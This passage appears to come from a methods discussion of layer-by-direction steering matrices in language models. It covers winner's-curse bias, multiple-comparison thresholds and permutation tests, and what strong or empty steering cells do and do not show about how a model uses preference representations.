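The largest entry in the matrix will usually overstate the true effect. If no direction had any effect and each entry had independent noise with a standard error of 0.03, the largest of 1,024 entries would still average about 0.10. Ye and colleagues tested for this bias when comparing vector sources. They chose the source layer, injection layer and strength on one set of questions, scored the choice on another, and repeated this for five random splits. Vectors from the last token of the prompt still scored 20 to 29 percentage points higher than vectors averaged over an answer.

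Testing each cell also requires a correction for the number of cells. Kocielnik and colleagues use a threshold of 3.5 standard deviations. With eight random vectors whose effects follow a normal distribution, an ineffective direction would pass this threshold about 0.7% of the time, which would give about seven false positives in a matrix of 1,024 cells.

*Temporal Dynamics of Ensemble Face Representations Under Magnocellular- and Parvocellular-Biased Visual Inputs* tests a whole matrix of brain-decoding scores using permutations across participants. Its correction for multiple comparisons, threshold-free cluster enhancement, gives a cell more weight when its neighbours also show an effect. For a language model, an experimenter could shuffle the concept labels, recompute every direction and record the largest entry in the resulting matrix. After a few hundred repetitions, the largest entry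 in the real matrix should exceed at least 95% of the maxima from the shuffled ones. The gradient estimate would reduce the computation enough to make this practical, but the experimenter would still have to confirm the selected cells with real injections on new prompts.

### What a strong or empty cell leaves open

A strong cell shows that the model can respond to a direction at that layer, but not that it normally uses the direction there, because an injection can create a signal that ordinary text would not. Testing normal use requires changing information already present, for example by removing it or replacing it with activations from another run. Gilg and colleagues replaced activations and found that the token at the end of the user's message mattered for the choice of task, mainly in the middle layers. In their steering experiments, they applied the direction to the tokens that describe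 the tasks, so the two results concern different parts of the computation.

A cell can show no steering effect even when the probe is accurate, for several possible reasons. Gilg and colleagues' probe predicted preferences better in Qwen-3.5-122B than in Gemma, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.87 on new tasks, but none of their methods steered Qwen to a degree comparable with Gemma. They suggest that steering may interact differently with Qwen's architecture, which uses only some of its parts for each token. The larger model might also represent preferences differently.

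Several perpendicular probes also tracked preferences, so a failed injection rules out only the direction tested. A matrix with one direction per layer could show no effect at a layer where another direction would have worked.
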